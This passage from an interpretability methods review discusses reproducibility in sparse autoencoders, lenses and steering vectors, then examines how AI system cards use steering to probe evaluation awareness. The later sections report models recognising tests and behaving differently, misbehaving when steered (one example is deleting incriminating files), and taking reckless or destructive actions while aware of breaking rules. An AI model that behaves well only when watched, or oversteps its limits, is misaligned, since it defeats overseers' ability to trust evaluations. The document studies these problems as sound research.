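| 18 | None | 0% | 0.23 | 20.8 |
| 18 | 5, 10 or 20 times | 0.8% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 30 | None or 20 times | 0% | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 5 or 10 times | 0.8% | 0.28 | 0.31 |

At layers 7 and 18, the unreported cutoff makes no difference because the extreme activations have such large norms that all three cutoffs remove the same tokens. At layer 30, the choice between 10 and 20 changes the same SAE's total error from 28 to 7 percent. At layer 18, skipping the filter gives a better total score than filtering correctly, even though the SAE fails badly on the unfiltered data.

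Scores also depend on whether researchers compute them before or after normalization. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 take normalized activations as input. Delisle and Tan found that, for one of these SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was 1.03 times the total error with normalized activations and 10.9 times with the original ones.

### Seed dependence in the rest of the dictionary

Removing the dominant direction makes the top-ranked features recur across runs, but it has little effect on whether the other features recur. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred in another run, whether or not the direction was removed. The random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, therefore also affects features unrelated to massive activations.

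Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the outputs of MLP layers, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as the same feature if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in no other. Some of these features had clear meanings, so a single training run can miss features that researchers would want to find.

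An undisclosed seed can also create false agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched Gemma Scope features between neighboring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

The most detailed measurements come from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. The second group shrank with more training but levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

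They found that the unstable features matter little. Deleting randomly chosen unstable features did much less damage than deleting stable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. This may be compatible with the finding that the most important features recur least, because Delisle and Tan's unstable, highly damaging features make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary, while the deletion test averages over random samples. Both results are also consistent with the weak tendency for more important features to recur. The studies also used different training text and dictionary sizes, which could explain some of the disagreement.

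Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Each SAE seems to divide that region differently. A claim about the region could therefore replicate in a second run even if a claim about one of its features did not.

The type of SAE has a large effect on stability. With about the same number of active features, 0.3 percent of features were unstable in a ReLU SAE with a penalty on feature strength, compared with 10 percent in a TopK SAE, but the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (83 percent, compared with 89 percent). Delisle and Tan avoided this loss of accuracy in GPT-2 by adding a strength penalty to TopK, but the share of all features that recurred rose only from 46 to 57 percent.

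How researchers pair the features matters much less. Two of the studies compared one-to-one pairing with taking the most similar feature in the other run and found almost no difference. In the third, switching to one-to-one pairing changed the results for GPT-2's top 50 by less than 0.3 percentage points when the ranking used all tokens.

### Skipping tokens in the Jacobian lens

Token filtering also affects lenses, which translate a middle-layer activation into words. The simplest one, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and applies the model's final normalization and output weights directly to the activation. Anthropic researchers proposed a refinement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, they compute how a small change in the activation at position $t$ would change the final-layer activation at that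 position and every later position $t'$, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix, $J_\ell$. To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ before applying the same normalization and output weights. They argue that this corrects for differences in how layers represent information, and so reveals meaningful content in earlier layers where the logit lens gives unreadable results.

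A self-described beginner tested this on GPT-2 small with a separate implementation, comparing how high each lens ranked the model's most likely next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. It also did better at predicting tokens up to five positions further on, which is closer to what the Jacobian lens is for. The first fit used only 30 texts, but using 150 did not change the outcome.

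This is weak evidence against the original claim. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and Anthropic's examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. The Anthropic researchers also describe the lens's output as noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, accepts the paper's main claims and calls the lens useful but limited in practice.

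In this test, the choice of positions to average over changed the early-layer score by a factor of 20 but didn't change which method did better. When the average included every position, the correct token's median rank in the early layers averaged 8,320. Skipping the first 16 positions of each text improved this to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. The logit lens still did better at every layer, with median ranks between 1 and 43. Massive activations on the first token cannot fully explain the improvement, because skipping 16 positions already excludes that token and skipping 32 improved the rank much further.

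When the tester kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in $J_\ell$, the Jacobian lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. This apparent reversal came from the lens ranking common tokens first, whatever the prompt. Across all 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them generic filler such as commas and spaces. The entries the tester kept came from two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions.

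## Strength, position and layer in steering experiments

Researchers use probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders to read a model's activations, and steering to change them. If adding a vector to the activations during a run shifts the model's behaviour, that is causal evidence that the vector's direction can influence the output. AI developers also use steering in safety assessments. But the result depends on how researchers build the vector, how strongly they add it, and at which tokens and layer. One attempt to repeat a well-known steering result on other models shows how much each of these choices can matter.

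### Building a vector from contrasting answers

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, use a common recipe. For each question $x_i$, they take one answer that shows the behaviour they want, $y_i^+$, and one that does not, $y_i^-$. For honesty, the question might be "Is the sky often blue?" and the answers "Yes" and "No". They run both versions through the model, record the activation $a$ at the answer token, and average the differences:

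$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right].$$

In later runs, they add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at the layer where they recorded the activations. They use layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, usually with $\alpha = 1$.

### When centering cancels and when it does not

The vector $v$ equals $m^+ - m^-$, the mean activation for one set of answers minus the mean for the other. Subtracting the same vector $\mu$ from every activation changes nothing:

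$$(m^+ - \mu) - (m^- - \mu) = m^+ - m^-.$$

If a paper computes its steering vector as the difference between the mean activations of two sets, subtracting a shared mean $\mu$ from every activation doesn't change the vector, so readers can reproduce it even if the paper doesn't report this centering. But if the paper then scales each centered activation to length 1 before averaging, the result depends on $\mu$, because $\mu$ affects each activation's direction. Centering each set on its own mean, as CCS does, makes the difference zero.

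As in CCS, subtracting a common mean cannot remove the effect of the answer word, so if the honest answer were always "Yes", $v$ would partly encode that word.

Centering matters much more for a vector built from a single dataset. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation as $x_i = \alpha_i f + b + \varepsilon_i$, where $f$ is the direction they want, $b$ is an offset shared by all the model's activations, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Averaging removes most of the noise but leaves $\bar\alpha f + b$, so they estimate $b$ from a sample of ordinary training text and subtract it.

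They tested this with short fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. Without centering, the vectors for all three genres in GPT-2 XL pointed most strongly to the same five words, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centering, the top words were "enchanted" for fantasy, "humankind" for science fiction and "exhilar" (a fragment of "exhilarating") for sports.

In a second test, they steered GPT-J to perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, average accuracy was 29.2 percent without centering and 45.7 percent with it, but centering did not help at every layer. They expected the largest gains where the shared offset was strongest, but their measurements across layers did not support this. Subtracting a large offset also shortens the vector, and they do not describe matching the lengths, so part of the accuracy difference could come from a change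 in steering strength.

A centered vector of this kind is still a difference between two means, the second of which is computed over ordinary text. Choosing that text is like choosing a baseline in attribution.

### Principal components and a confusing name

Some researchers use the first principal component instead of a mean. Without centering, this is the top direction of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top,$$

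where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. If the mean is large, the second term dominates. For the activations $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$, the uncentered component is $(1, 0)$, the shared offset, while the centered one is $(0, 1)$, the direction in which they differ.

If researchers apply the method to differences between paired activations, centering has the opposite effect. Suppose the differences for two pairs are $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$. Their mean, $(3, 0)$, is the ordinary steering vector. Without centering, the component points the same way as this vector. Centering subtracts the mean, so the component becomes $(0, 1)$, which is perpendicular to the steering vector.

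Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, take the first principal component of such differences but do not specify in their method description whether they center the differences first. They also compare "DiffMean", which they define as the mean of the paired differences, with "Mean-Centering", which they define as the difference between the two sets' means. With paired data, these are the same vector. The name "Mean-Centering" comes from Jorgensen and colleagues' method, which subtracts the mean activation on general training text, so someone who relied on the name alone could easily build a different vector.

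### Why a coefficient needs a norm

A steering coefficient means little without two lengths, that of the vector and that of the activation. The relative size of the push is

$$r = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{\|h\|}.$$

A steering vector with norm 10 is 20 percent as long as an activation with norm 50 but 2 percent as long as one with norm 500. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, adding it rotates the first activation by about 11 degrees and the second by about 1 degree. If it is parallel, it changes only their length, and the model's next normalization step largely removes that change from the input to the component that follows.

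Some researchers scale $v$ to length 1 and others keep its original length, so $\alpha = 1$ can describe very different interventions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports vectors in Gemma 2 2B with lengths from 2.4, for natural versus artificial objects, to 149, for an arithmetic answer. At the same $\alpha$, the intervention for the arithmetic answer adds a vector 62 times as long. Longer vectors also disturbed the model more on unrelated prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.96 across 27 concepts.

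Jorgensen and colleagues tested three vectors on GPT-2 Small and found that the best coefficients were 65, 80 and 5. Without the vectors' lengths, readers cannot tell which of the three interventions was strongest.

Activation norms also vary within a text. In LLaMA2-7B, a single coordinate of the first token's activation can be 2,622, so a steering vector of length 10 is less than 0.4 percent of that token's norm. Adding the same vector at every position therefore affects some tokens more than others.

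Even reporting the relative size leaves the length of the steered activation unspecified. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation until its cosine similarity with the steering direction reached a chosen target, and then set its length separately. At a target of 0.7, making the activations 20 percent longer instead of keeping their original length lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the effect on the steered behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Their probes had found little information about these concepts in the length, but the length still affected how fluently the model wrote.

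### One token or all of them

Researchers can add the vector at the last prompt token, at every prompt token, at each token the model generates, or everywhere. Gao and colleagues raised the coefficient for each option until most outputs became corrupted or incoherent, and used that value as the upper limit for their experiments:

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
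| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

A coefficient of 10 is well past the limit if the researcher steers the whole prompt, but at most a fifth of the limit if they steer only its last token. The experiment stopped after 32 generated tokens, and the limits for steering generated tokens might be lower with longer outputs because the effects of repeated steering could accumulate.

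### The middle layer and later layers

Many researchers steer at the middle layer by default. Billa tested this by building a vector from prompts about Paris and London and adding it to prompts about London. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". At layer 13, the middle of the model's 26 layers, the vector did not change the completion. In OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers, the middle layer (layer 8) also failed, while layer 13 worked. A layer number is therefore only useful together with the model's depth.

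High probe accuracy did not indicate where steering would work. On Gemma, a trained linear probe identified the concepts with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer. For prompts that continue a sequence, such as the months of the year, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The logit lens was a better guide. Across 24 concepts, steering tended to work better when the logit lens already gave the correct answer at some layer for a larger share of prompts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

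Steering at the middle layer can still work. For refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, Billa found strong effects from the middle layer onward. The main tests also used single-token answers, which favors layers where a direction can push the output towards a particular word. For the sequence prompts at layer 24, the paper reports an increase of 0.350 in one comparison and 0.157 in another, without explaining the difference.

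### Three claims about rhyme planning

In Anthropic's rhyme experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and injected one for "green", the ending changed only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a planned-word feature made the line end in that word 70 percent of the time.

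Jacopin separates this result into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break, well before the rhyme word.
3. Features for the planned word are already active there.

A model that chose its rhyme at the last moment could also respond to steering at a single position just before the rhyme word, so the evidence for planning depends on the second and third claims.

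Jacopin tested the claims on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The features came from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs, but each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. Anthropic's researchers had found their features by tracing back from a particular completion. Jacopin had no tool for doing this with the open transcoders, so he searched for features whose output directions promoted rhyming words.

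In the first experiment, each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word. Jacopin set the features for the natural rhyme to $-s$, added a feature for another rhyme at $+s$, and tried every position and eight values of $s$. Here are the best results for the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme:

| Model | Transcoder features | Natural rhyme | Best $s$ | Increase over baseline | Probability reached |
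|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 | -out | 25 | 9,974,880-fold | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 | -ee | 25 | 806,260-fold | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 25 | 33,860-fold | 0.009 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 1 | 157-fold | 0.0000045 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 5 | 16-fold | 0.0000018 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 10 | 5.4-fold | 0.0000015 |
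| Qwen3 1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 3.8-fold | 0.0000008 |

Each combination responded at only one position, which supports the first claim. But only the first two reached probabilities high enough to change the text. A 33,860-fold increase still left the injected word with a probability below 1 percent because the baseline was so small.

### The strength and the feature

Anthropic's report left out the steering strength. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and using a single value for every model would have understated most of the effects. For the -teen rhyme in Qwen3 0.6B, the effect weakened steadily as the strength rose above 1.

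The choice of feature mattered even more. In the third row of the table, injecting the top feature for the rhyme group produced only a 3.5-fold increase, while injecting the feature closest to the specific target word, "myself", produced the 33,860-fold increase. For the -teen rhyme, however, the broader feature worked about three times better than the specific one.

Suppressing the natural rhyme also had inconsistent effects. In three of the Qwen3 combinations, injecting the new feature without suppressing the old ones retained 96 percent, about 33 percent and about 7 percent of the full effect. In all seven combinations, the "suppressed" features were inactive at the position where steering worked. Setting an inactive feature to $-s$ adds a second steering vector, pointing away from the natural rhyme, rather than suppressing anything. The experiment therefore did not test Anthropic's method,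 which suppressed active features.

### What random features reveal about position

Steering might work best at the last token before the rhyme word for a reason unrelated to rhyme. An intervention there can affect the next word directly, while an earlier one can affect it only through attention. To test this, Jacopin took the top three combinations and replaced the injected feature with random features and random directions.

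None of the 60 random draws raised the target word's probability above 0.00007 at any position. But random features often increased the probability of their own top word, and always at the last token. This happened in 10 of 10 draws on Gemma, 9 of 10 on Llama and 6 of 10 on Qwen3. The position of the effect therefore seems to be a general property of steering in these models, while its size depends on the feature. In Qwen3, even the size was weak evidence, because the real feature gave the target word only four times the probability that the best random feature gave its own top word.

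Jacopin had preregistered a stricter test, which required that no random draw raise the target's probability more than tenfold. Only Gemma passed. In the other two models, whose target words were "that" and "myself", many random draws raised the target's tiny probability by a factor of 10 to 200. Jacopin discloses this and judges the controls by absolute probability instead. The change is reasonable, but someone who reported only ratios could have reached a different conclusion from the same runs.

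### Looking for a plan at the line break

Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, so Jacopin checked every active feature there in case the search had missed the relevant ones. The share of features that pointed to the upcoming rhyme was lower at the line break than mid-line in four of the seven combinations, and less than 0.07 percentage points higher in the other three.

Jacopin also ended the prompts at the line break, because a model prompted up to just before the rhyme might have had nothing left to plan. The models then wrote the whole last line, producing 8,640 lines in total. On Gemma, injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end barely changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which keeps the original -out rhyme.

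The result also depended on how successes were counted. By the measure Jacopin had registered, the number of Gemma lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720. But some of these lines repeated "around" or rhymed with the copy that steering had put at the start. Among lines that did not contain "around", the number fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin did this recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory. By either count, the effect was far below Anthropic's 70 percent.

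In the last test, Jacopin copied whole activations from one poem to another in Gemma, without using features or a steering strength. The two poems were identical except for the final word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. Copying the activation at the line break, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the copying. The difference was not statistically significant, and the test could have detected an effect of about 1.4 percent.

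These experiments are good evidence that the line break does not control the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. The evidence is somewhat weaker for the other models, where every test relied on the features Jacopin could find. The experiments provide little evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Jacopin estimates to be 100 to 1,000 times larger. Planning may appear only above some size, which is why Jacopin speaks of a boundary condition. Anthropic's researchers themselves found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined.

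### Hooks, tokenizers and software versions

Some of the choices that affected Jacopin's results were in the code. Researchers record activations by attaching a function called a hook at a particular point in the model. Jacopin's earlier code attached it after the MLP, although the transcoder was trained on activations from before the MLP. This error made three rhyme features on Gemma appear active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, when all three were exactly zero with the hook in the correct place.

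The steering results did not reveal this error because steering uses only a feature's output direction. Jacopin found it by checking how well the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output. At layer 25, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.945 with the real output when the hook was in the right place. With the hook in the wrong place, the reconstruction was worse than predicting zero everywhere.

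Another silent error occurred because the code assumed that the tokenizer would add a start token. Qwen3's tokenizer did not, so the experiment measured the probability of "self" instead of "myself". Newer versions of the supporting software also changed one of the main results from 0.777 to 0.687 with the same model weights. Readers might not be able to reproduce that number from an otherwise complete description of the method if it left out the software versions.

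Jacopin's method for ranking features had a similar problem. In a comparison on Llama, the code first ranked features by their effect on their own layer, and the cross-layer transcoder appeared useless, changing the target's probability by less than 0.000001. Ranking features by their largest effect on any layer raised the change to about 0.9.

### Rhyme planning in larger Qwen3 models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found a partial version of the effect in larger open models. They distinguish forward planning, where an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or rhyme later, from backward planning, where the representation also shapes the words before that word or rhyme.

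One study tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the first lines of rhyming couplets. At the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the features for its rhyme by −3 and added the features for another couplet's rhyme at 7 times their original strength. They found both numbers by manual search and published them, along with their code. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, about 40 percent of the completed couplets followed the new rhyme.

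This is evidence of forward planning, but the researchers found little backward planning. They took lines the models had written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered models finish them. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the lines written with steering did not seem to lead up to it any better.

Their analysis of the internal features suggests that, near the end of the second line, the model attends back to the end of the first and retrieves the sound it has to match. Changing the stored sound would then change the rhyme even if the model did not choose a word until just before writing it. An effect from steering at an early position shows that the model uses information from that position, but does not show when it chooses the word.

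The two studies' results are compatible. Their models overlap only at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen's steering worked mainly at 8 billion and above. The studies also scaled features differently. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied each feature's natural activation, which preserves the features' relative strengths and leaves inactive ones at zero, while Jacopin gave every feature the same fixed strength whether or not it was active.

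Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning over shorter distances. When Qwen3 14B completed "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" made it more likely to write "an" instead of "a". When they steered models towards a particular word in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night". This result was sensitive to steering strength.

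### The same vector on different inputs

An average effect can hide many failures. Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 datasets of questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. Steering made the desired answers more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent depending on the dataset.

Steering worked better on datasets where the differences $a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)$ pointed in similar directions. It also worked better where the two sets of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Researchers can check both before steering. Braun (2025) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer study of the same data, that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

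Similar inputs can also need different strengths. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues recorded the coefficient at which a concept first appeared in the model's output. They compared pairs of prompts for which adding the concept changed the activations in similar directions. This similarity did not predict whether the two prompts needed similar coefficients (a correlation of −0.03).

Braun and colleagues also built vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompts, which differed in whether they included instructions, examples or a completed answer. The cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but they all steered the model about equally well. A second team could therefore reproduce the change in behaviour with a vector that points in a very different direction. That would confirm that steering works, but it would not support a claim that the original vector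 is the model's only direction for a concept such as honesty.

The number of training examples affects the vector too. With 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples, vectors built from the same kind of prompt differed so much that Braun and colleagues could not reliably compare prompt types. With 200 to 500 examples, the vectors were nearly identical (cosine similarities above 0.99).

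## What developers' safety assessments disclose

When AI developers release a model, they usually publish a system card that describes how they tested it and what risks they found. Most of the evidence is about the model's behaviour, but some cards also draw conclusions from steering and sparse autoencoders. Those conclusions depend on the same preprocessing choices as the ones in research papers, and they are harder to check because the developer keeps the model's weights private.

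### Steering against evaluation awareness

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. The audit focused on evaluation awareness, which means that a model detects a test and may behave differently as a result. During training, the model's outputs increasingly identified test scenarios as looking like tests, and harmful behavior rarely followed. Its good results might therefore overstate how well it would behave in real use. Discarding the runs in which it mentioned a test would not solve this problem if it could also detect tests without mentioning them.

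Anthropic trained an SAE on one training snapshot and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the ten features whose activation increased most included several for fake or fictional content. The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Four were features from this comparison, six were other SAE features, and four were vectors built from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

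The table shows how often the model mentioned a test before steering, and how often it misbehaved before and after. The last column gives the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, without steering.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
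| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the synthetic temptations, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often, but steering against only some of them increased misbehaviour. In a further experiment, another AI model held longer conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and rated its conduct. Steering against several of the directions raised the ratings for concerning behaviour, mostly because the model followed harmful instructions. The ratings never exceeded those of Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

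Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains part, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over these models on some tests. It also acknowledged that it could not rule out the simpler explanation that some of its vectors mix evaluation awareness with a direction for ethical behaviour.

### What the steering strength affects

Anthropic does not give the steering strength. It says it tuned the strength "ad hoc" to get the largest visible effect without making the outputs incoherent, and that the longer conversations needed a lower value. This affects the two main conclusions differently.

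The first conclusion is that evaluation awareness influences behaviour. Searching for the largest effect makes it easier to find one, but Anthropic included a good control for this: it steered against ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, and saw no misbehaviour. If each random feature was tested on all 100 synthetic scenarios, that is 0 cases in 1,000, so chance and general damage to the model are unlikely to explain misbehaviour rates of 8 or 9 percent.

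The second conclusion is that Sonnet 4.5 behaves no worse than its predecessors even when steering suppresses its evaluation awareness. Tuning the steering for the largest effect makes this test stricter. The comparison also disadvantages Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet 4 was not steered, and Anthropic expects that model to be somewhat sensitive to evaluation awareness too. But on the synthetic temptations, Sonnet 4.5's worst steered result was only two or three fewer cases of misbehaviour out of 100 than Sonnet 4's. Without results at several steering strengths, readers cannot tell whether misbehaviour had levelled off or would have kept rising until the outputs became incoherent.

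The control is also weaker for the four contrast vectors. Anthropic set all the SAE vectors to the same length, but multiplied the contrast vectors by a single coefficient, which left their relative lengths unchanged. In Billa's experiments, contrast vectors differed greatly in length. The random features match the SAE vectors in length, so they cannot show the effect of a random vector as long as a given contrast vector. Anthropic's main example of changed behaviour, in which the model deletes incriminating files, uses a contrast vector.

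Each contrast vector also comes from a single pair of prompts, and Braun and colleagues found that even 5 to 30 examples gave unstable vectors. Anthropic prints all four prompt pairs in full, which is more than many papers do, but does not report trying other wordings.

### What the Sonnet 4.5 card states

The next table covers three analyses in the card's section on model internals: the comparison of training snapshots, the steering experiments, and a test of whether the features predict behaviour without steering. For the last test, Anthropic generated ten responses to each of the 100 synthetic scenarios. The features distinguished good from bad behaviour better than chance, but only weakly.

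| Choice | Comparing snapshots | Steering | Predicting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Partly stated: "middle layer" | Partly stated: same SAE for some vectors | Partly stated: same SAE |
| Tokens | Partly stated: averaged, exclusions not found | Stated: vectors from the last token, added at every token | Partly stated: averaged, exclusions not found |
| Centering | Not found | Not found | Not found |
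| Scaling | Not found | Stated: common length for SAE vectors only | Not found |
| Steering strength | Does not apply | Not found | Does not apply |
| Baseline or control | Stated: early snapshot, ordinary documents and chats | Partly stated: random features, matched to SAE vectors only | Partly stated: chance level |
| How chosen | Partly stated: features, but not the layer | Partly stated: strength tuned ad hoc | Partly stated: reason for using an earlier snapshot |

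Anthropic may have chosen well even where a choice is marked "Not found", and some of the gaps are harmless. Centering could not have changed the contrast vectors, because a mean subtracted from both sets of activations cancels in their difference. It could have changed the SAE, but Anthropic's earlier SAEs had few dead features without centering.

Anthropic scaled the SAE vectors to a fixed multiple of the average activation norm at the relevant layer. Even if the company published the multiple, readers couldn't calculate the strength of the push without knowing which tokens went into the average. Suppose the first token in a sequence has a norm of 2,600 and the other 99 have a norm of 50. The average is 75.5 with the first token and 50 without it, so including it would make the push 51 percent stronger at the same multiple. Anthropic has not disclosed whether Claude models have such extreme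 activations.

Anthropic reports that the reconstruction error of its sparse autoencoder (SAE) stayed stable across training snapshots, but gives no figures. This stability would be more informative if readers knew whether the error included tokens with extreme activations, which can hide large errors on other tokens.

For the prediction test, Anthropic summed the activations of four features into one score. If one feature typically has values near 10 and the others near 1, the first will mostly determine the sum. Anthropic also tested each feature separately, which reduces the risk that a dominant feature hid a useful signal in the others.

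Anthropic removed transcripts that a classifier had marked as garbled but does not say how many. If steering garbled 20 of 100 outputs and 8 of the remaining 80 showed misbehaviour, the rate would be 8 percent of all outputs or 10 percent of the readable ones. The second figure is closer to Sonnet 4's rate of 11 percent.

### Newer models

Anthropic has continued to use this kind of evidence. In another of its cards, it includes a section on inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness and uses SAE features to investigate cases where a model deceived people by leaving things out.

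Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers a more capable model, whose SAE read "a middle layer" about two-thirds of the way through, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card's methods. The phrase "middle layer" in the Sonnet 4.5 card is therefore only a partial disclosure, since it could mean the halfway point or a layer well beyond it. In Billa's experiments, a difference of that size sometimes determined whether steering worked.

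Some newer conclusions are also more ambitious. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicate it is aware of breaking the rules as it does so. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

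The newest card covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the card's main measure of evaluation awareness works differently from the Sonnet 4.5 experiments. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect evaluation awareness to a specific choice the model made.

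Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The cutoff and the meaning of the scores are public, so readers know what the percentages are supposed to measure. But the scores are judgments about the readouts, and could change with different readouts, a different investigator or a different judge. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, researchers instead changed the activations and measured the effects.

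The percentages also don't show how much evaluation awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognizes a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise accept, or it might take a risk because it thinks nothing is real. Either case could score 6 or more, but only the first would make the model look safer than it is. cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and that the card's wording makes it unclear how common the awareness is.

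Other developers' system cards can cover the same concern without using activations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded. This measure requires no choice of layer, centering or steering strength because it uses text. But it cannot detect awareness that the model does not write down, which is why Anthropic turned to steering.

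### How much depends on the internal evidence

Anthropic can fairly reply that no release decision depends on a single steering coefficient. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, it concludes overall that the model is very likely among the most trustworthy yet released, based on the "preponderance of the evidence" from many assessments, most of them behavioural. It also calls the science of assessing alignment "extremely nascent" and says better methods for tuning steering strength would increase confidence in steering experiments.

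The internal evidence still helps readers judge how far to trust the behavioural tests. If steering against evaluation awareness had caused misbehaviour in half of the scenarios, the original rate of zero would have been much less reassuring. An error in the steering experiment could therefore affect how readers interpret many other results in the card.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines the company's evidence in a more formal argument. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report supports that claim with the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how Anthropic trained the models in question. Separate claims concern the models' ability to act covertly and the safeguards that would limit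 any harm. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

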